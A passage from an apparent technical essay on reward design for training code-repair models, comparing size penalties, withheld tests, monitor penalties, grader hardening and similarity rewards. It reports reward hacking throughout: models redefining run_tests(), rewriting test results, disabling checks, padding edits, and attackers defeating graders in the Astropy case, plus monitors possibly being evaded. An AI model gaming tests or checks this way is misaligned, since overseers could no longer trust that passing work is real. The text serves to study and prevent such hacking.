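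Ke and colleagues' reward has no reference size, and adding one would not be enough. Suppose a group contains six reference fixes, one shortcut and one genuine repair that changes eight lines. The shortcut would get the same reward as the reference fixes, but dividing by the group's standard deviation would give the longer repair an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the group's only failure. If the algorithm subtracted the mean without dividing, the longer repair's advantage would be only about −0.02 with a β of 0.05.

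Removing the bonus does little to discourage legitimate fixes. The policy no longer earns extra reward for finding a neater fix than the developer's, but it isn't penalized for doing so. However, the change doesn't discourage a harmful edit that is the same size as the developer's fix, such as the online shop's new default.

### Size after withheld tests

Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues already deduct for size only when an attempt passes. A trainer could make that condition stricter by using tests that the policy can neither see nor edit:

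$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta P & \text{if the attempt passes every withheld test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

P is a size score between 0 and 1, and β is less than 1. With a β of 0.3, every correct edit earns at least 0.7, however long it is, and making no edit earns 0. In the electricity example, the special case would fail a withheld test for 10 p.m., so both real fixes would earn more.

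The rule still rewards a harmful edit if no withheld test covers it. For example, if none of the tests sends an unsigned order, the policy can turn off `REQUIRE_SIGNATURE` without losing reward. The rule can also reject work that follows the task description if a withheld test checks for something the description doesn't mention.

If partial success earns no reward, a weak model may fail every attempt at a task and learn nothing from it. Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on programs with machine-checked proofs. A model trained with a pass-or-fail reward wrote verified programs for 71.0% of the test tasks, while one that also received partial credit reached 93.5%. A trainer could keep partial credit but cap it below the lowest reward for a correct edit.

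Ma and colleagues also used withheld tests to grade patches to real projects, and training raised the share of issues resolved from 59.6% to 72.5%. Their reward had no size term, so this result doesn't show how withheld tests and a size penalty would work together.

### Fixed penalties and permission

A fixed penalty depends on the kind of edit the policy makes, not its length, so the nine-line file that rewrites pytest's results would receive the same penalty as a one-character change to a test.

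Repair tools used similar rules before language models. *Cost-Aware Automatic Program Repair* (2013) describes a search for a correct program that keeps the total cost of its modifications within a budget. *Program Repair via Direct State Manipulation* (2018) presents JDIAL, which lets the programmer choose which statements it may modify. A training penalty differs from these limits on a search algorithm because it has to outweigh what the policy gains by breaking the rule.

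Without a bonus for small edits, Zhu and colleagues' formula would give a passing edit at most 0.10 and a failing one −0.20. A penalty for editing protected files would have to exceed 0.30 to make a passing edit that changes them score lower than a failing edit that leaves them alone.

Ma and colleagues set their penalties so that telling the proof checker to assume a fact earns less than an honest partial proof. A program that passes because the policy altered the specification also earns less, between −1 and 0. Before each attempt starts, they also fix the number of things to prove, so the policy can't improve its score by giving itself less to prove. The trained models improved a great deal, but the results don't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the reward.

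The main drawback is for tasks that require changing a protected file, such as writing tests or updating a dependency. A trainer can instead list the protected files that each task may change. For tasks built from real commits, the list could be the protected files the developer changed. This rule doesn't restrict what the policy writes in a permitted file, so a policy allowed to update a test's expected discount from −10 to −8 could also make the test accept any number. Neither rule catches a special case or a deleted check in ordinary code.

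### Penalizing or discarding detected hacks

A penalty can also depend on a monitor that checks each attempt for cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests this with Qwen3-4B. In its coding environment, the grader calls `run_tests()`, and the model can replace it by defining its own version in its answer.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In the project's early runs, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked about 79% of the time on test problems.

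When the monitor flags an attempt, the trainer can subtract a penalty or discard the attempt so that it doesn't affect the update. With a monitor that was always right, penalties held the hacking rate near zero, while discarding left it at 0.9%. The difference probably came from answers that solved the problem and also replaced the test function. The monitor didn't count these as hacks, so they stayed in training and became more common.

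With less accurate monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded flagged attempts and in one that penalized them. However, at the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Penalizing a false alarm teaches the model to avoid good code, whereas discarding the attempt only wastes it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) adds that heavy discarding leaves too few attempts in some groups and effectively shrinks the training batch.

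One failed run shows how large a penalty has to be. Its simulated monitor was right 90% of the time. A passing answer earned 3 points for correctness and 0.5 for format, and the penalty was 3 points:

- A detected hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer.
- An undetected hack earned 3.5.
- The average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5, or 0.8.

Hacking therefore still earned a higher reward than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would reduce the average to −0.1. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from the hack divided by the detection rate, here 3/0.9, about 3.3. A larger penalty also makes each false alarm more damaging.

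*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from earlier training examples. It compared penalties with inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable during training so that the model is less likely to hack under ordinary instructions. Inoculation prompting reduced hacking faster, and both methods brought it below 20%. But performance on the real task kept improving only with penalties, or when the researchers had removed the hacked examples before reinforcement learning began.

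*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* points out that a policy may also learn to evade the monitor. In the early Qwen3-4B runs where hacking took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, though there were too few runs to establish the cause. Small harmful edits would also be harder to detect than a replaced `run_tests()`, which is visible in the answer itself, because the effect of an edit such as a changed default depends on code elsewhere.

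### Repairing the grader

Instead of penalizing a shortcut that passes, a trainer can make it fail. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this process:

1. The system runs the reference solution to see which files it changes. From then on, it copies only those files or folders from an agent's work into a separate container for grading.
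2. A model that can read the grader's code tries to pass without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a model acting as the fixer changes the grader or narrows the list of copied files.
4. The system keeps the repair only if it passes a review, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.
5. The attacks start again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening, and stronger models then attacked the result. These are the rates for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

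| Share of attempts | Original grader | Separate container only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without seeing the grader | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair a function in Astropy. The separate container still accepted the agent's whole project folder, so an attacker could replace the tests. After the fixer restricted the copied files and added its own tests, the attacker disabled the NumPy function that compared the answers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. The attacker later invented answers for the tested cases, skipped tests and ended the run early, and the fixer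 made another repair after each attack. Claude Opus 5 then failed to cheat in all three attempts, even with access to the grader's code, but it succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once.

The checks in step 4 protect honest work. Without them, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed, because some repairs blocked legitimate solutions.

Zeng and colleagues told the attackers to cheat, so the rates measure how easy the graders were to fool, not how often a policy would try to fool them. They leave the effect on reinforcement learning for future work. Hardening a grader also protects only what the task asks it to check. If the task is to make the refund page show cancelled orders, the shop's new default completes it, and a grader can reject that change only by also checking other pages.

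### Counting the whole environment

A trainer could include changes to installed packages, environment variables, services and databases in the size count. In the theatre example, the line that the policy added to an installed package would count as one line instead of none. But the real fix changes six lines, so the shortcut would still earn more if it passed. Clean-copy scoring works better here because it makes the shortcut fail.

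Including changes to the environment in the size penalty is more useful when the agent repairs a live system and there is no diff to apply to a clean copy. But database rows and lines of code have no natural common unit, so the trainer has to choose a weight for each kind of change. Installing a necessary package could also add thousands of lines to the count, which would push the policy to write its own version instead.

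Generated files need a similar change. The grader could run the generator on the submitted definition file and count only the generated lines that differ from the generator's output. In the parcel company's project, the proper fix would then count as one line instead of 2,401, and a hand edit to the generated code would now be penalized.

### Changed behaviour instead of changed text

The reward could use a probe's result in place of edit distance:

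$$r(M) = 0.1 - b(M) \quad \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests}$$

Here b is the share of inputs on which the policy's version and the reference fix give different answers. The electricity function has only 288 possible inputs (12 × 24). Suppose the original function is wrong on 60 of them. Both honest fixes correct all 60 and earn a reward of 0.10. The shortcut corrects one and leaves 59 wrong, so its b is 59/288, or 0.205, and its reward is about −0.10.

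If the trainer compared each edit with the original program instead of the reference fix, it would count 60 changed answers for the reference fix and only one for the shortcut. The penalty would then favour the shortcut even more strongly than a size penalty does. Without a reference fix, a trainer would need to identify the inputs that the task is about and penalize changes only on the rest.

*CROCODIL* includes a limited version of this idea. Its reward gives credit for not breaking passing tests, but this covers only behaviour that already has tests. Probes could also check untested behaviour. Replaying a day's calls to the online shop would expose the new default if a page other than the refund page requested the orders of a customer who had cancelled one. A probe would expose the disabled signature check only if it included an unsigned payment order.

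Probes would also penalize some honest repairs. In Rajan's audit, more than half of the patches that differed on a case in the issue were harmless. The audit cost about five cents per patch, so probing 16 attempts at each of Zhu and colleagues' 4,141 training tasks would cost about $3,300 at the same rate.

A behaviour penalty also doesn't discourage over-editing. A 60-line rewrite that always gives the right answers would get the same reward as a one-line fix, so a trainer who wants reviewable changes still needs a size term.

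### Similarity to the reference fix

SWE-RL, a training method published in February 2025, rewards a patch for its similarity to the one a developer wrote. Its tasks come from GitHub pull requests, and the policy receives an issue and the surrounding code. The reward is the similarity score, or −1 if the output has the wrong format.

This reward doesn't depend on tests, so skipping a test or rewriting its result doesn't raise it. A special case also scores poorly if it doesn't look much like the real fix. But a wrong patch can still score well if it looks almost exactly like the reference. In the electricity example, a copy of the 45-token fix with one wrong month would score nearly as well as the fix itself.

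A similarity reward also marks down valid alternatives. In the price-adding function, replacing the loop with `return sum(prices[:n])` gives the right total for any ordinary `n` but looks nothing like changing `range(n - 1)` to `range(n)`. A size penalty would also mark down this fix because it is longer, but a similarity reward would mark down even a different correct fix of the same length. Combining similarity with tests would catch more wrong near-copies but would still disadvantage these alternatives.

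### A rule that backfired

Adding a rule to the reward can create a new shortcut. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes training a model to suggest several related edits at once. One version of the reward added 0.1 for a response with two edits and 0.2 for three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a single edit. The bonus applied only if a language model had scored the response at least 0.7 for quality.

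The team compared nine versions of the model trained with some form of this bonus and nine trained without it:

| Median | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits per response | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Estimated acceptance rate | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| Estimated rejection rate | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Badly formed edits | 0.56% | 0.73% |

Some models had learned to add pointless edits, such as trivial comments, which the team describes as reward hacking. The team removed the bonus and moved such trade-offs into the judge's instructions. The acceptance and rejection rates come from a language model's judgments, not from users. The two groups also differed in other ways, and the team makes no statistical claims.

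The team also compared penalties for badly formed edits. Models penalized only for serious errors tended to complete code more accurately than models also penalized for clumsy but working edits. A strict size penalty could also reduce accuracy if it makes the policy avoid correct but untidy solutions.

### Asking instead of penalizing

Instructing the model to preserve the existing code doesn't change the reward, so a shortcut gets no extra reward for being short. The instruction also requires no training, but its results vary.

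In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the instruction reduced over-editing. It also raised the solve rate in 40 of 50 settings. The models that had over-edited the most improved the most. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort nearly halved its average excess, to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed. Smaller open-weight models solved an average of 82.8% of tasks with the instruction, compared with 78.8% without it.

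*CROCODIL*'s stricter and more detailed instruction worked less well. It raised the share of Olmo 3 7B's edits that passed every test from 12.4% to 19.3% on code by Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it from 24.1% to 12.7% on Olmo's own code. On tasks that Olmo solved both with and without the instruction, its edits were smaller for code by only one of the five models. Training with the size penalty gave a higher pass rate than the instruction on code by all five. GPT-4's repairs of Verilog programs also became less accurate when Ke and colleagues asked for small edits.

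The tasks may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues' reference fixes are all tiny, which favours such an instruction, while *CROCODIL*'s edits come from real pull requests and vary more in size. Olmo 3 7B also often couldn't complete *CROCODIL*'s tasks, whatever instruction it was given.

An instruction to keep edits small can still lead a model to leave out part of a task, but training doesn't reinforce the omission unless the reward favours it. Since the instruction is easy to test, a trainer could try it first and add a size penalty only if the model still rewrites too much.
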